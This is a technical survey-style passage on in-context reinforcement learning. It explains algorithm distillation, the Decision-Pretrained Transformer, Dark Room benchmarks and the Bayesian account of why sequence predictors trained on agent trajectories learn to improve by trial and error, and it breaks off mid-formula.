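# When Sequence Prediction on Non-Agent Trajectories Yields In-Context Reinforcement Learning

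## In-context reinforcement learning and the question about its training data

A neural network does in-context reinforcement learning when it improves its decisions by trial and error while its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed. The network takes in a running record of its actions on a task and their outcomes, and its later actions earn more reward than its earlier ones. Everything it has learned about the task is in that record, so if someone clears the record, the network has to learn the task again.

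This subject combines two branches of machine learning. Reinforcement learning studies agents that act to collect reward, and sequence prediction studies models that predict how a sequence will continue, as language models do with text. In 2022, a group at the AI company DeepMind showed that a model can acquire in-context reinforcement learning from sequence prediction alone when the training sequences are records of other agents learning. It is still an open question how much of that condition is necessary.

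### Next-step prediction

Most of the models discussed here are transformers, neural networks that process sequences. A transformer receives a sequence of tokens and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Tokens may be pieces of words or, in a game, positions, moves and rewards. The transformer's central operation, attention, combines the information at each place in the sequence with information from earlier places. The context window is the longest sequence the model can take in at once.

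The model is trained on recorded sequences, so the actual next token is always known. At each step the log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token, and an optimiser adjusts the weights to lower the average. Suppose that a walker in the records steps left 70% of the time in some situation. A model that gives "left" a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of about 0.61 there, compared with 0.76 for a model that gives it 0.9 and 0.69 for one that gives it 0.5. The average loss is lowest at 0.7, whether or not stepping left was a good choice. In general, the average loss exceeds its lowest possible value by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the model's, which is zero when the two match and positive otherwise. The log loss is therefore minimised by the true conditional distribution of the data, which is the probability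 of each next step, given everything before it, under the process that produced the records. Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, prove this for models that take a whole dataset as context, on the condition that some setting of the weights can represent the true distribution.

A model at this optimum also adapts to what it receives, although its weights do not move. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, consider training sequences that come from many different sources, such as dice with different loads, with no label to identify the source. The best predictor is then a mixture, in which the forecast for each source counts in proportion to how probable that source is, given the sequence so far:

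P(next | past) = Σ P(source | past) × P(next | source, past), summed over the sources.

Suppose someone picks at random between a coin that lands heads 80% of the time and one that lands heads 20% of the time. Before any toss, the best forecast for heads is 50%. It rises to 68% after one head and to about 76% after two. The same formula gives all three forecasts, which differ only because the context has grown.

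Real networks approximate this optimum, and experiments have tested how closely. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) compared trained networks with the ideal solution on prediction tasks and on bandit tasks, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among several options with unknown payouts. The networks behaved like the ideal solution and had a similar computational structure. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter test to the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, a model that learns to predict the best action for a task from a record of interactions with it. In the bandit tasks used, the order of past choices and payouts carries no information, so an ideal Bayesian reasoner would ignore it. The trained models' action probabilities shifted when the order changed, even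 where their scores stayed close to those of a Bayesian method.

### Dark Room

Dark Room, an environment used in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022), illustrates the basic vocabulary of reinforcement learning. It is a 9×9 grid of cells, one of which is the goal. The agent, meaning whatever chooses the actions, cannot see the goal. It starts at the centre, receives its own coordinates, and at each step moves one cell left, right, up or down, or stays put. It gets a reward of 1 each time it reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. After 20 steps the episode ends and the agent returns to the centre, while the goal stays where it was. Each goal position is a different task, so there are 81 tasks.

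The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, or over a longer run of episodes; many definitions give later rewards less weight. A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick its actions. In the textbook case, described in *Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026), the agent faces a Markov decision process, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, and an optimal policy needs only the current state as input. Dark Room is different because the coordinates don't include the position of the goal, so a policy that used only the coordinates would behave the same way wherever the goal was. A good policy for Dark Room has to depend on the history of positions, actions and rewards, and a model with a long context window can express such a policy.

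Exploration is the search for information about where reward lies, and it often means giving up immediate reward. In Dark Room, the agent can reach at most 20 of the 80 cells outside the centre in one episode. Searching the whole room therefore takes at least four episodes, and in practice more, because the agent has to cross cells it has already visited to reach new ones. Once it has found the goal, it should go straight there in later episodes. A corner is eight moves from the centre, which leaves twelve steps of the episode for collecting more reward. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier actions led to a reward. In Dark Room, the moves that bring the agent to the goal earn nothing until the last one.

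Laskin and colleagues wanted tasks that a model could not recognise at first sight. In Dark Room, only the rewards reveal the task, and the episodes are short enough for several to fit in a transformer's context window. Dark Room has since become a common benchmark. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists ten further papers that demonstrate some generalisation on it or its variants.

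### Four tests

Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, define in-context reinforcement learning broadly. They require fixed weights and a context that improves later decisions, but they allow that context to contain demonstrations by others, retrieved memories or written feedback. A demonstration can supply at test time what training did not, so a narrower definition with four parts is more useful for asking what a model has learned from its training data.

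The weights must be frozen during the test. Otherwise any improvement might be ordinary training under another name.

The task must be unseen, which in Dark Room means a goal cell that no training record used, since a model could otherwise follow a memorised route. A new goal cell in a familiar room is a mild change. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points to a larger one, a bandit whose best arms are the opposite of those in training, where performance still rose as the context grew.

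In what Chen and colleagues call online deployment, the model starts with an empty context. Each action it takes in the environment produces an observation and a reward, which are added to the context it uses to choose the next action. In offline deployment, the experimenter supplies a finished context and the model only acts on it. The difference matters because a model deployed online has to find informative experiences through its own actions.

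Finally, the return must rise as the context grows, which Moeini and colleagues call in-context improvement, because a high return from the first step could come from a policy that happens to suit the new task. Run and Ding propose a useful supplementary check, which is to present the same observation with two different contexts and see whether the action changes in the direction the evidence supports. For example, an agent at the centre of Dark Room should move toward the upper left corner if its context shows a past reward there, and toward the lower right corner if the past reward was there instead.

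Training a model to copy expert demonstrations does not teach it to keep improving in context. Laskin and colleagues tested two models in Dark Room, filling their contexts with episodes from various stages of another agent's training. The model trained only on expert trajectories improved slightly, then stayed at the level of the episodes in its context. The model trained on full learning histories, from an agent's first poor episodes to its last good ones, kept improving until it was close to optimal. Given good episodes, the expert-trained model would have performed well only by matching the agent that produced them.

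Predicting better is not enough for in-context reinforcement learning either, because a model that only predicts chooses no moves and so has no return that could rise. For example, a model might receive the record of someone else's walk through Dark Room and forecast the walker's next position. Its forecasts improve after a hundred steps, when the record shows that the walker drifts towards the left wall. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) would count this as in-context learning, since it applies the term to any sequences in which context non-trivially lowers the loss on later predictions. The model might even come to predict exactly which cell gives reward. Its forecasts could help something that does choose moves, but turning a forecast into a choice is a further step.

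A model passes if it enters a room with a new goal, wanders, finds the goal in an early episode, and takes a shorter route to it from then on. The context has changed the model's behaviour and earned it more reward. The four tests then show that the model makes better choices, but not that it pursues a goal, which would require it to keep steering towards one outcome by changing its means when circumstances change. A model that repeats a route that once led to reward would do well in Dark Room, but if a wall blocked that route, it might walk into the wall for the rest of the episode.

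### From recurrent networks to recorded histories

Researchers studied in-context reinforcement learning before it had that name. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) used reinforcement learning to train a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next, across many randomly drawn tasks. At each step, the network received the current observation, its last action, the reward that followed and a flag for the end of an episode. Its internal state persisted through all the episodes on one task and was reset for the next task. Because training maximised the total reward over all those episodes, exploring in the first episode could be worthwhile if it led to more reward in the second. The slow learning algorithm that adjusted the weights produced a fast one that ran in the network's activations.

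In one experiment, the network had to find a target in small mazes it had not seen in training. Its successful runs took 52.4 steps on average in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. Episodes three to five brought no further improvement, taking between 42.6 and 43.9 steps, which is consistent with training that covered only two episodes per maze. Duan and colleagues also saw the network occasionally forget where the target was and search again.

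Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) developed the same approach in parallel in *Learning to reinforcement learn*. They trained a network to play two-armed bandits, and with its weights frozen it did better on new ones than Thompson sampling, a standard method that samples a possible payout rate for each arm from the current posterior and plays the arm with the highest sample. When they removed only the reward from the network's input, performance fell to chance, so the improvement had depended on reward information in the context.

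Both networks learned by acting and collecting reward, but a side experiment by Duan and colleagues showed that a network can also learn a policy that adapts to reward by imitating recorded actions. On their hardest bandit setting, with 50 arms and 500 pulls, their network earned 438.9 on average, against 463.7 for the Gittins index, a mathematically derived strategy. When they instead trained the same network by supervised learning on records of the Gittins index's choices, it performed as well as the index.

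Laskin and colleagues took this route with transformers in 2022, using the saved learning histories of reinforcement learning agents as training data. They called this method algorithm distillation. Their transformer was trained to predict only the actions, with positions and rewards given as input. According to *Reward Is Enough* (2025), they also coined the term in-context reinforcement learning, and research on it then grew rapidly, mostly with small models trained from scratch in games or robotics. Moeini and colleagues noted in 2025 that the robotics work had stayed in simulation.

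Moeini and colleagues' survey divides the field by training method. In reinforcement pretraining, which descends from RL², the network learns by collecting reward across tasks. In supervised pretraining, it learns to predict actions in a dataset. The survey discusses a criticism by Krishnamurthy and colleagues that such models adapt because people explicitly trained them to, on data from reinforcement learning agents or experts. Moeini and colleagues reply that this does not apply to reinforcement pretraining, because it puts no constraint on how the network comes to act well, but they concede that it may be true of supervised pretraining. They list as an open problem why recent models generalise better than early ones.

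By 2026, some researchers had turned to changing environments, where old entries in the context can mislead the agent. Run and Ding complain that many evaluations report only success on held-out tasks or average improvement with longer prompts, which do not measure whether an agent can recover when the task changes partway through. The four tests are enough for a stationary task such as Dark Room, but passing them there is little evidence that an agent could cope with a moving goal.

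### What the training records contain

The criticism about explicit training raises the question of which property of the data matters. A learning history combines many properties: its actions respond to reward, its return rises from beginning to end, exploration comes before exploitation, and failures appear alongside successes on the same task. The dataset also contains thousands of such histories. A predictor at the optimum of the log loss should improve in context because, if the recorded agent would do better next, the most accurate continuation of the record is to do better next. This argument explains why such records can suffice, but it does not show that a model needs them.

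Laskin and colleagues hypothesize that earlier models failed to improve by trial and error because their data did not show learning progress, or because their contexts were too short to capture it. Their main evidence is a comparison with a model trained on expert trajectories. That model had the same architecture and the same long contexts, but it failed to learn in context in most environments, so long contexts alone cannot be the explanation. But expert trajectories lack exploration as well as learning progress, because an expert goes straight to the goal. Laskin and colleagues themselves attribute the failure to this gap, since the model has to begin by exploring at test time and its training data contained no examples of exploration. The comparison therefore does not show whether in-context learning depends on the rising return in the training data, the exploration, or the dependence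 of actions on reward.

Separating these properties requires data that has some of them but not others, such as episodes that improve although nobody was learning, the moves of an actor that ignores reward, or the evolution of a physical system with no actor.

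## Training on the learning histories of agents

Algorithm distillation, which trains a transformer on saved learning histories, is the best-documented way to get in-context reinforcement learning from prediction alone.

### How algorithm distillation works

Laskin and colleagues draw a task at random, such as reaching a particular goal cell in Dark Room, and train an ordinary reinforcement learning agent on it until the agent performs well. The algorithm that trains this agent is called the source algorithm. They save every observation, action and reward in order as one learning history. They repeat this with a new agent and another random task until they have thousands of histories.

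In the second stage they train a transformer on the histories. They cut out a stretch of consecutive steps that spans several episodes, and the transformer predicts each action in the stretch from everything before it. For N histories of T steps each, the loss is

L(θ) = − Σₙ Σₜ log P_θ(aₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ | hₜ₋₁⁽ⁿ⁾, oₜ⁽ⁿ⁾).

Here θ stands for the transformer's weights, aₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ is the action the agent took at step t of history n, oₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ is its observation at that step, and hₜ₋₁⁽ⁿ⁾ contains all its earlier observations, actions and rewards. In practice, hₜ₋₁⁽ⁿ⁾ goes back only to the start of the stretch.

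This is the log loss for actions alone. It has no term for how good an action was, so the transformer has to predict the recorded agent's mistakes as well as its successes. The distilled model also receives no target score, only the rewards of past steps, unlike the earlier Decision Transformer, which predicts actions given a desired return.

Finally, the researchers freeze the weights and deploy the model online in a new task. The model samples each action from its predicted action probabilities, and the oldest steps drop out of the context once it is full.

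### Why predicting a learner means predicting improvement

Laskin and colleagues argue that a model can predict a learning agent accurately only if it predicts the agent's improvement. Suppose an agent steps towards the goal 30% of the time in its first episode, 40% in its second, 50% in its third and 60% in its fourth. A model that predicts the fourth episode by averaging the first three puts the probability of such a step at 40% and has an average loss of 0.75. A model that copies the third episode has a loss of 0.69. A model that predicts 60% has the lowest possible loss, 0.67, and its predictions form a better policy than any in its context.

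During the test, the model's predictions become its actions. If these actions are slightly better than those in its context, the new episodes improve the context, and its next actions are slightly better again. In an unfamiliar task, the model also needs the rewards in its context, because only they indicate which changes are improvements.

The training signal can also be weak. In this example, predicting the agent's improvement lowers the loss by only 0.02 compared with copying its latest episode, and many agents improve far more slowly. A model with limited capacity or too little data could therefore come close to the lowest loss without learning to improve.

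Lin, Bai and Mei (2023), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, put a bound on how far the trained model's performance can differ from its source's. If no reward exceeds 1 in size, then with probability at least 1 − δ the expected total rewards of the two over T steps differ by at most

c T² (√(log(𝒩T/δ) / n) + √ε),

where c is a constant, n is the number of histories, 𝒩 measures how many distinguishable algorithms the model could represent, and ε measures how far the best setting of its weights falls short of the source. The factor T² appears because errors of imitation add up over T steps and a single wrong action can affect the rewards of all the steps that follow. Lin and colleagues also construct transformers that closely approximate some near-optimal bandit algorithms, so ε can be small in those cases.

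As the number of histories grows, the first term of the bound shrinks and the model's performance approaches that of its source. The bound also implies that a poor source produces a poor model, however many histories there are. The guarantee covers only new tasks drawn from the same distribution as the training tasks.

### The experiments

The first experiment by Laskin and colleagues used a bandit with ten arms and 100 pulls, and tested the model on tasks from a different distribution than the training tasks. The source algorithm was Upper Confidence Bound (UCB), which pulls the arm with the highest sum of average payout so far and a bonus for arms it has rarely tried. The reward lay under odd-numbered arms 95% of the time in training and under even-numbered arms 95% of the time in the test, so a model that had only learned to prefer odd arms would have done badly.

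The distilled model scored nearly as well as UCB on the reversed bandits. RL², the recurrent network trained by reinforcement learning, adapted to bandits like those in training but not to the reversed ones. A model trained on expert records did poorly on both. It beat random guessing on bandits like those in training, but a fixed preference for odd arms could alone explain that.

The other experiments required navigation. The source algorithms, A3C and DQN, are standard methods for training neural networks by reinforcement learning. Here, many copies of the agent acted in parallel.

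| Environment | Task | Source algorithm | Histories | Final return compared with RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Room | Find a hidden cell in a 9×9 grid; 20 steps per episode | A3C, 100 actors | 2,000 | Equal |
| Key-to-Door | Find an invisible key, then an invisible door, in a 9×9 grid; 50 steps | A3C, 100 actors | 2,000 | Equal |
| Watermaze | Find a hidden platform in a 3D maze, seen as 72×96-pixel colour images; 50 steps | DQN, 16 actors | 4,000 | Within 13% |

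Laskin and colleagues treated RL² as an approximate upper limit because it trained for a billion steps of direct interaction with the environments, while the distilled model trained only on saved records. The distilled model also learned in a harder version of Dark Room, a 17×17 grid with a single reward for reaching the goal, so almost every reward in the context is zero.

Key-to-Door gives the strongest evidence that the model can handle new tasks within a familiar family. The key and the door can each be in any of 81 cells, which makes 6,561 tasks. The training histories covered fewer than 2,000 of them, and the model came close to the best possible return on tasks that were mostly new. Dark Room has only 81 tasks, so 2,000 histories are enough to cover each goal about 25 times unless the experimenters hold some goals back. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm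 Distillation* (Ma, Zheng and Xiao, 2026) reserved a tenth of the goals for testing, and its distilled models still learned to reach them in context.

The method also works on a simulated robot arm. Son, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning*, trained distilled models on Meta-World, a set of manipulation tasks, and tested them with new object and goal positions. The success rate was 86% for reaching, 88% for pushing, 96% for picking up and placing an object, 67% for sweeping and 73% for inserting a peg.

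### Training on expert episodes alone

The most informative control is the model trained only on expert trajectories. Its return stayed flat or fell as the test went on in both versions of Dark Room and in Watermaze, which Laskin and colleagues attribute to the lack of exploration in its training data.

The model's return rose slightly in Key-to-Door. Each episode there begins in a random cell, so the model sometimes started near the key. According to Laskin and colleagues, this occasionally let it identify the key's location without much searching.

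The blog post *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's In-context RL paper* offers a different explanation. Every expert episode ends in reward, so the data contain no examples of how an agent behaves after a failure, and the model cannot learn to respond differently to different rewards. On this account, the model picks a goal position seen in training and keeps walking there, whether or not it is rewarded. The small rise in Key-to-Door is some evidence against this, since the model apparently made some use of a reward once it had one. On both explanations, the problem is that the data contain no unrewarded episodes followed by a change of behaviour.

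Good examples in the context did not close this gap. In the earlier test, both models started with another agent's episodes in their contexts, but only the distilled model kept improving. It reached near-optimal performance sooner when those episodes were better, so it used them but was not limited to copying them.

A less drastic intervention is to keep the learning histories but change their mixture. Run and Ding call this mixture the critical design variable in this family of methods. In *Filtering Learning Histories Enhances In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) scored each history for improvement and stability, then resampled the dataset so that high-scoring histories appeared more often. This raised the distilled model's average return by 8.8% in four Dark Room-type environments. When 30% of the histories came from agents acting at random, the gain was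 27.8%.

These gains could have causes other than improvement in the data. The improvement score adds a history's average return to the gap between its best and worst episodes, so it also favours agents with higher returns overall. In the second dataset, the filter could help just by removing records of random behaviour. The gains are evidence that the choice of histories matters, but not that returns have to rise within them.

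### Learning faster than the source

In the navigation experiments, the distilled model needed far fewer steps than its source algorithm to reach a good return on a new task, although the source ended with a slightly higher return. The model learned faster because it imitated selected parts of the source's record, and those parts showed faster learning than the whole. The result is therefore consistent with the bound by Lin and colleagues, under which a distilled model performs like its source.

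One such part is the record of a single actor. A3C ran 100 actors at once and pooled what they learned, so each actor benefited from the experience of the other 99. Together the actors used many steps, but each improved quickly relative to the number of episodes it had played. Laskin and colleagues saved each actor's history separately, so the transformer learned to imitate an agent that improves that quickly.

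They obtained a similar effect with a single actor by leaving out episodes. They ran A3C on 2,048 Key-to-Door tasks for 2,000 episodes each and kept every tenth episode, so each episode in the resulting 200-episode histories reflected ten episodes of learning since the one before. A model trained on these histories learned new tasks much faster than the source algorithm did. The larger changes between episodes should also strengthen the training signal, because copying the previous episode predicts the next one less well.

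The model's faster learning at test time depends on earlier training on 2,048 runs, which contained about 4.1 million episodes. From these the model could learn the size of the room, the effect of each move and the fact that the key and the door stay in place. The source algorithm starts each task with none of this knowledge. For an agent that has it, a single reward is enough to reveal the position of the key or the door, so the blog post suggests that the distilled model may follow a simple shortcut back to the place of its last reward. Before the first reward, however, the model cannot infer from any amount of training where to go. It has to find the reward by itself, whereas the recorded actor could use other actors' discoveries.

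A distilled model inherits some of the slowness of its source algorithm. Son and colleagues point out that many reinforcement learning algorithms change their policy gradually, sometimes by design, so a recorded agent may keep repeating poor actions after it has found better ones. A model that predicts the agent's actions accurately will repeat them too. To address this, they train the same transformer to predict observations and rewards as well. Before each move, the model simulates the results of several candidate actions and takes the one with the highest predicted return. This raised the success rate for peg insertion from 73% to 83%, but did not improve reaching or pushing. Unlike imitation alone, this method explicitly selects actions for reward at test time.

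Changing the source algorithm can have a much larger effect. Son and colleagues trained a related model, the In-Context Decision Transformer, on histories from PPO, a widely used algorithm, and separately on histories from SAC, which they had not tuned for these tasks. The model succeeded in 95% of attempts at picking and placing and 96% at sweeping when trained on PPO histories, but in 17% and 4% when trained on SAC histories. This fits Lin and colleagues' prediction that a poor source limits the model.

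### How much history the model needs

A context has to be long enough to contain signs of learning. Laskin and colleagues varied its length in a grid environment and found that the model needed a context of two to four episodes to become nearly optimal. In-context learning began to appear at about one episode, probably because a context of that length still holds most of the previous episode when a new one starts. Earlier sequence models had much shorter contexts. In Atari games, which can last for thousands of steps, the Decision Transformer took in only 10 to 17 steps at a time.

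Recording complete learning histories takes more compute when the tasks are harder. For *XLand-100B*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2024) used 50,000 GPU hours to record them for 28,876 grid-world tasks, in which an agent may have to trigger up to nine hidden rules before it can reach its goal. They also built a simpler dataset of 10,000 tasks without such rules. A model distilled from the simpler dataset raised its average return on unseen tasks from about 0.28 to 0.4 over 500 episodes, and a model distilled from the larger one reached a similar level sooner. The recorded agents had finished training at about 0.9.

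Even on its training tasks, the model solved the simple ones but did worse as the number of rules grew. Context length may be part of the reason. A history in the larger dataset has about 122,000 steps, and the longest context was 4,096 steps, about 3% of the history, which would often contain little learning. The way the histories were made may also have hurt performance. To speed up data collection, Nikulin and colleagues had already trained their agent on many tasks, so many histories begin with high rewards and contain less improvement than those of an agent starting from scratch.

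Training one model on different kinds of environment has also proved difficult. In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) report that an earlier model, which applied algorithm distillation across several domains, did well on its training tasks but had limited success on unseen ones. They trained the new model to predict a skilled demonstrator's action at every step, whatever the recorded agent had done. With demonstrations in the context, it scored 63% higher than its predecessor on held-out robot-arm tasks. However, they also used a dataset about three times as large and a different way of generating actions, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the new training target.

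### A compressed memory

Ma and colleagues tried to remove the need for a long context window. Their method, recurrent algorithm distillation, uses one transformer to choose actions and another to compress old experience. The first transformer receives the most recent steps in full and a fixed number of memory vectors that summarise everything earlier. In Dark Room, it receives at most 25 recent steps, little more than one episode, and 15 memory vectors.

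When the space for recent steps is full, the second transformer turns those steps and the old memory into a candidate summary c. The memory z then changes according to

z ← (1 − g) · z + g · (c + δ),

where δ is a learned correction and g is a set of learned values between 0 and 1, one for each component of the memory. A value near 0 preserves the old content, and a value near 1 replaces it. The last few steps stay in full, and the rest of the space becomes free. Ma and colleagues first train the second transformer to produce summaries from which another network can reconstruct the original steps. They then train the whole system to predict the source algorithm's actions, which favours keeping the information that those predictions require.

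They tested the memory on a bandit task with an interruption. The agent makes 50 pulls, takes random actions with zero reward during a delay, and then makes 50 more pulls on the same bandit. A good agent should remember which arms gave high rewards and ignore the delay. The training histories came from running UCB on 1,000 bandits, always with a delay of 50 steps. The test used 100 new bandits with delays of 0, 50, 100 and 200 steps.

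All the models imitated UCB well when there was no delay. With a delay, a distilled model with a 50-step window lost its early experience and had to explore again. A model with a 300-step window handled the familiar delay of 50 but did much worse at 100 and 200. The recurrent model matched UCB at both longer delays.

The model with the 300-step window failed even though it had not lost any information. With a delay of 200, the whole run is exactly 300 steps long, so it still fits in the window. But the training runs had lasted only 150 steps, so the model had not been trained to use the later positions in its context. This probably explains much of the decline.

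The test suits a compressed memory particularly well because UCB needs only the number of pulls and the average payout for each arm. Dark Room also requires little memory, since the agent mainly has to remember where the goal is. There the recurrent model earned more reward than ordinary algorithm distillation with an 80-step window and used about a fifth of the computation per action. Key-to-Door required more memory vectors and a longer record of recent steps, and the computation fell only to 42% of that used by ordinary algorithm distillation.

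The recurrent model is harder to train, because the error signal has to pass back through repeated updates of its memory. On the bandit with a delay of 50, it converged slowest, taking about 60,000 training updates to reach its best performance.

With a better memory, the model still depends on its source algorithm. In Key-to-Door, the recurrent model again earned more reward than ordinary algorithm distillation, but both earned less than the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, which trains on optimal actions, and the In-Context Decision Transformer, which takes desired returns as input. Ma and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the source algorithm, which was far from optimal on this task.

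## Shortcut, task inference or general learning algorithm

A model could increase its return on an unseen task in several ways. It might follow a fixed rule, such as going back to wherever a reward appeared. It might do task inference, using the context to identify which task it faces from a known family and then acting as that task requires. Or it might run a learning algorithm that would also work on kinds of task absent from its training data.

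An experimenter can distinguish a fixed rule from task inference by supplying evidence that the rule doesn't use. In Dark Room, a visit to a cell without reward shows that the goal is elsewhere. Suppose an agent can search a quarter of the room in one episode. It needs four episodes on average to find the goal if it picks a quarter at random each time, but 2.5 if it skips the quarters it has already searched. A model that wanders until it finds a reward and then keeps returning there doesn't use the evidence from empty cells, so it would search at the slower rate.

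Distinguishing task inference from a general learning algorithm requires a test task outside the training family. For example, the goal could stay in place within every training task but move one cell to the right after each test episode. If a model's hypotheses cover only fixed goals, none of them can fit rewards in two different cells. A more general learner could learn the pattern.

This second border is gradual. The bandit algorithm UCB assumes very little about the arms' reward distributions, but it is useless for navigating a maze. Inference over a wide enough family of tasks also amounts to a learning algorithm. A claim that a model has learned to learn therefore means little without a stated range of tasks.

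### The shortcut objection

Sceptics of algorithm distillation argue that a fixed rule could explain its results in Dark Room. They say the tasks are nearly identical because the room, the moves, the starting cell and the reward for reaching the goal never change, so the 81 goal positions count as 81 tasks only in an unusually narrow sense of "task". They add that the goal stays in place within each task, so the agent has all the information it needs after one success.

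If both premises hold, the model only needs to walk to where a reward appeared in the context, and wander if none has appeared. This rule requires neither planning nor weighing exploration against exploitation. Training on learning histories might refine the rule so that the model acts more clumsily the more the context resembles a beginner's early episodes.

Both premises are true of Dark Room. They show that the rule would suffice, but not that the model learned it, since a model that inferred the goal's position would behave the same way after its first reward. The two models would differ mainly in how they search before that reward, which is hard to tell from return curves. Dark Room therefore does not demonstrate a general learning algorithm, but the objection does not establish what the trained model does instead.

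The rule still applies to the other navigation tasks that Laskin and colleagues used, though it has to be extended. In Key-to-Door, the model has to return to two places in the right order from a random starting cell. In Watermaze, it has to recognise the place from images. In both tasks, the target stays fixed and a reward reveals it. Stronger evidence would come from a model that trained only on Dark Room and then learned in context to solve a task with keys and doors.

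### Random experience, correct answers

The Decision-Pretrained Transformer, or DPT, is a useful comparison because its training data need not show anyone learning. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, built each training example in four steps. They drew a task at random, collected a set of interactions with it, picked a query state, and labelled that state with the best action for the task. The interactions could come from an actor that moved at random. The transformer then learned to predict the label from the query state and the interactions, with the loss

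−Σⱼ log M_θ(a* | s, Dⱼ).

Here M_θ is the model with weights θ, a* is the best action in the query state s, and Dⱼ contains the first j interactions. Because the sum runs over all values of j, the model is trained to predict a* from few interactions as well as many.

Such a model explores even though no example showed it how. The bandit experiments used five arms, with average payouts drawn independently between 0 and 1. Before any pull, each arm has a 20% chance of being the best, so the most accurate prediction gives each arm 20%. Online, the model samples its actions from its predicted probabilities, so at first it tries the arms at random. As payouts accumulate, its predictions become more certain and it explores less. On new bandits of the same kind, its losses relative to always pulling the best arm matched those of UCB and Thompson sampling, two algorithms designed to explore.

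Lee and colleagues also trained a DPT on a 10×10 version of Dark Room with episodes of 100 steps. They trained on 80 goal positions and held out the other 20. A uniformly random policy generated all the training interactions. When the model received a record of such random interactions for a held-out goal, with an average return of 1.1, it then earned 61.5. If the record included a step onto the goal, the model walked straight there. Starting from an empty context, it solved the tasks faster on average than a model trained by algorithm distillation.

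The random records have no rising return and no change of behaviour after a failure, so in-context reinforcement learning requires neither in its training data. The labels, however, are chosen with knowledge of where the goal is, which is a strong form of selection for reward. They do not have to be perfect. When Lee and colleagues took both the interactions and the labels from agents they had trained with PPO, the model performed about as well as the original and better than algorithm distillation.

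### What the best predictor of actions does

One formula covers both methods. Let x be the history so far, M a task and a the next action to predict. For an ideal model, the probability π(a|x) equals the true conditional probability P(a|x). Every record came from some task, so P(a|x) is the sum of P(a, M|x) over all tasks. This gives the earlier mixture formula again, with tasks as the sources:

π(a | x) = Σ P(M | x) × P(a | x, M), summed over the tasks M.

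By Bayes' rule, the first factor, P(M|x), is proportional to how common the task was in training multiplied by the probability of the history in that task. Ma and colleagues derive this formula for algorithm distillation and conclude that the model infers the task and then acts as the source algorithm would in that task.

For complete histories, that description is misleading. If the source algorithm sees only the history, its choice given x does not depend on the task, so P(a|x, M) equals P(a|x) and comes out of the sum. The task probabilities add up to 1, leaving only the source algorithm. Lin and colleagues reach the same result. An ideal model of such a source does not need to infer the task unless the source does.

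A two-armed bandit shows when the sum collapses. One arm pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and arms A and B are equally likely to be the better one. Someone pulls A once and gets a payout, then pulls B once and gets nothing. By Bayes' rule, the probability that A is better is now 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 94%.

| Who chooses the next arm | Chance of A if A is better | Chance of A if B is better | Best prediction for A |
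|---|---|---|---|
| A source that sticks with the arm that paid | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A demonstrator who knows the better arm | 100% | 0% | 94% |
| The same source, when the model's context has lost the first two pulls | 80% | 20% | 50% |

The demonstrator's choice depends on the task, so the prediction has to reflect the model's uncertainty about the task, as in the DPT.

With a short context, the formula also still depends on the task. The source has the results of the two pulls but the model does not, and those results are related to which arm is better. If the context shows the source choosing A repeatedly, the model can infer that A probably paid earlier. (The figures in the last row assume that the source flips a coin when both arms or neither paid.) At test time, however, the context fills with the model's own choices, which reflect only the information the model had. The distilled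 model with a 50-step window lost its evidence in this way and had to explore again after a delay.

The collapse also fails when the source uses information outside its recorded history. In Laskin and colleagues' navigation experiments, each recorded actor's moves depended partly on other actors' rewards, so inferring the goal can help a model predict those moves.

### The proof that an ideal model does posterior sampling

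Posterior sampling is a method for acting when the task is uncertain. The agent draws one task from its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that task for an episode, and updates its beliefs with the results. For bandits, this is Thompson sampling. Lee and colleagues prove that an ideal DPT produces trajectories with the same probabilities as posterior sampling.

The proof assumes that the model fits the training distribution perfectly. The model then outputs the true probability of each label given the interactions, which is the total probability of the tasks in which that action is best. Drawing an action from this distribution is equivalent to drawing a task according to its probability given the interactions and taking that task's best action.

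The proof also requires that the actions in the context depend only on the observed history, a condition Lee and colleagues call compliance. The probability of a record is the product of the probabilities of its actions, state changes and rewards. Under compliance, the action probabilities are the same in every task, so they cancel when tasks are compared using Bayes' rule. A random actor, Thompson sampling and PPO therefore all lead to the same ideal model if they can produce the same set of records.

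Expert trajectories violate compliance because an expert's moves reveal the goal. This suggests a further reason why models trained on them fail to improve. Such a model has learned to infer the goal from the moves in its context, so when it starts out in an arbitrary direction, it treats its own moves as evidence that the goal lies that way.

For tasks with several steps, the proof covers a modified DPT that also receives the states and actions so far in the current episode. If the goal is equally likely to be at either end of a corridor, an agent using posterior sampling picks one end and walks there. An agent that draws a new guess at every step would move back and forth in the middle. The modified DPT learns from examples in which the earlier steps of the episode were also optimal, so after one step left it predicts another. The DPT in the experiments lacks this input and only approximates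 posterior sampling, except in bandits, where the two versions are the same.

Lee and colleagues use the result to limit the model's regret, the reward it loses compared with an optimal policy. Over K episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions, the expected regret is at most of the order

C × H^(3/2) × S × √(AK),

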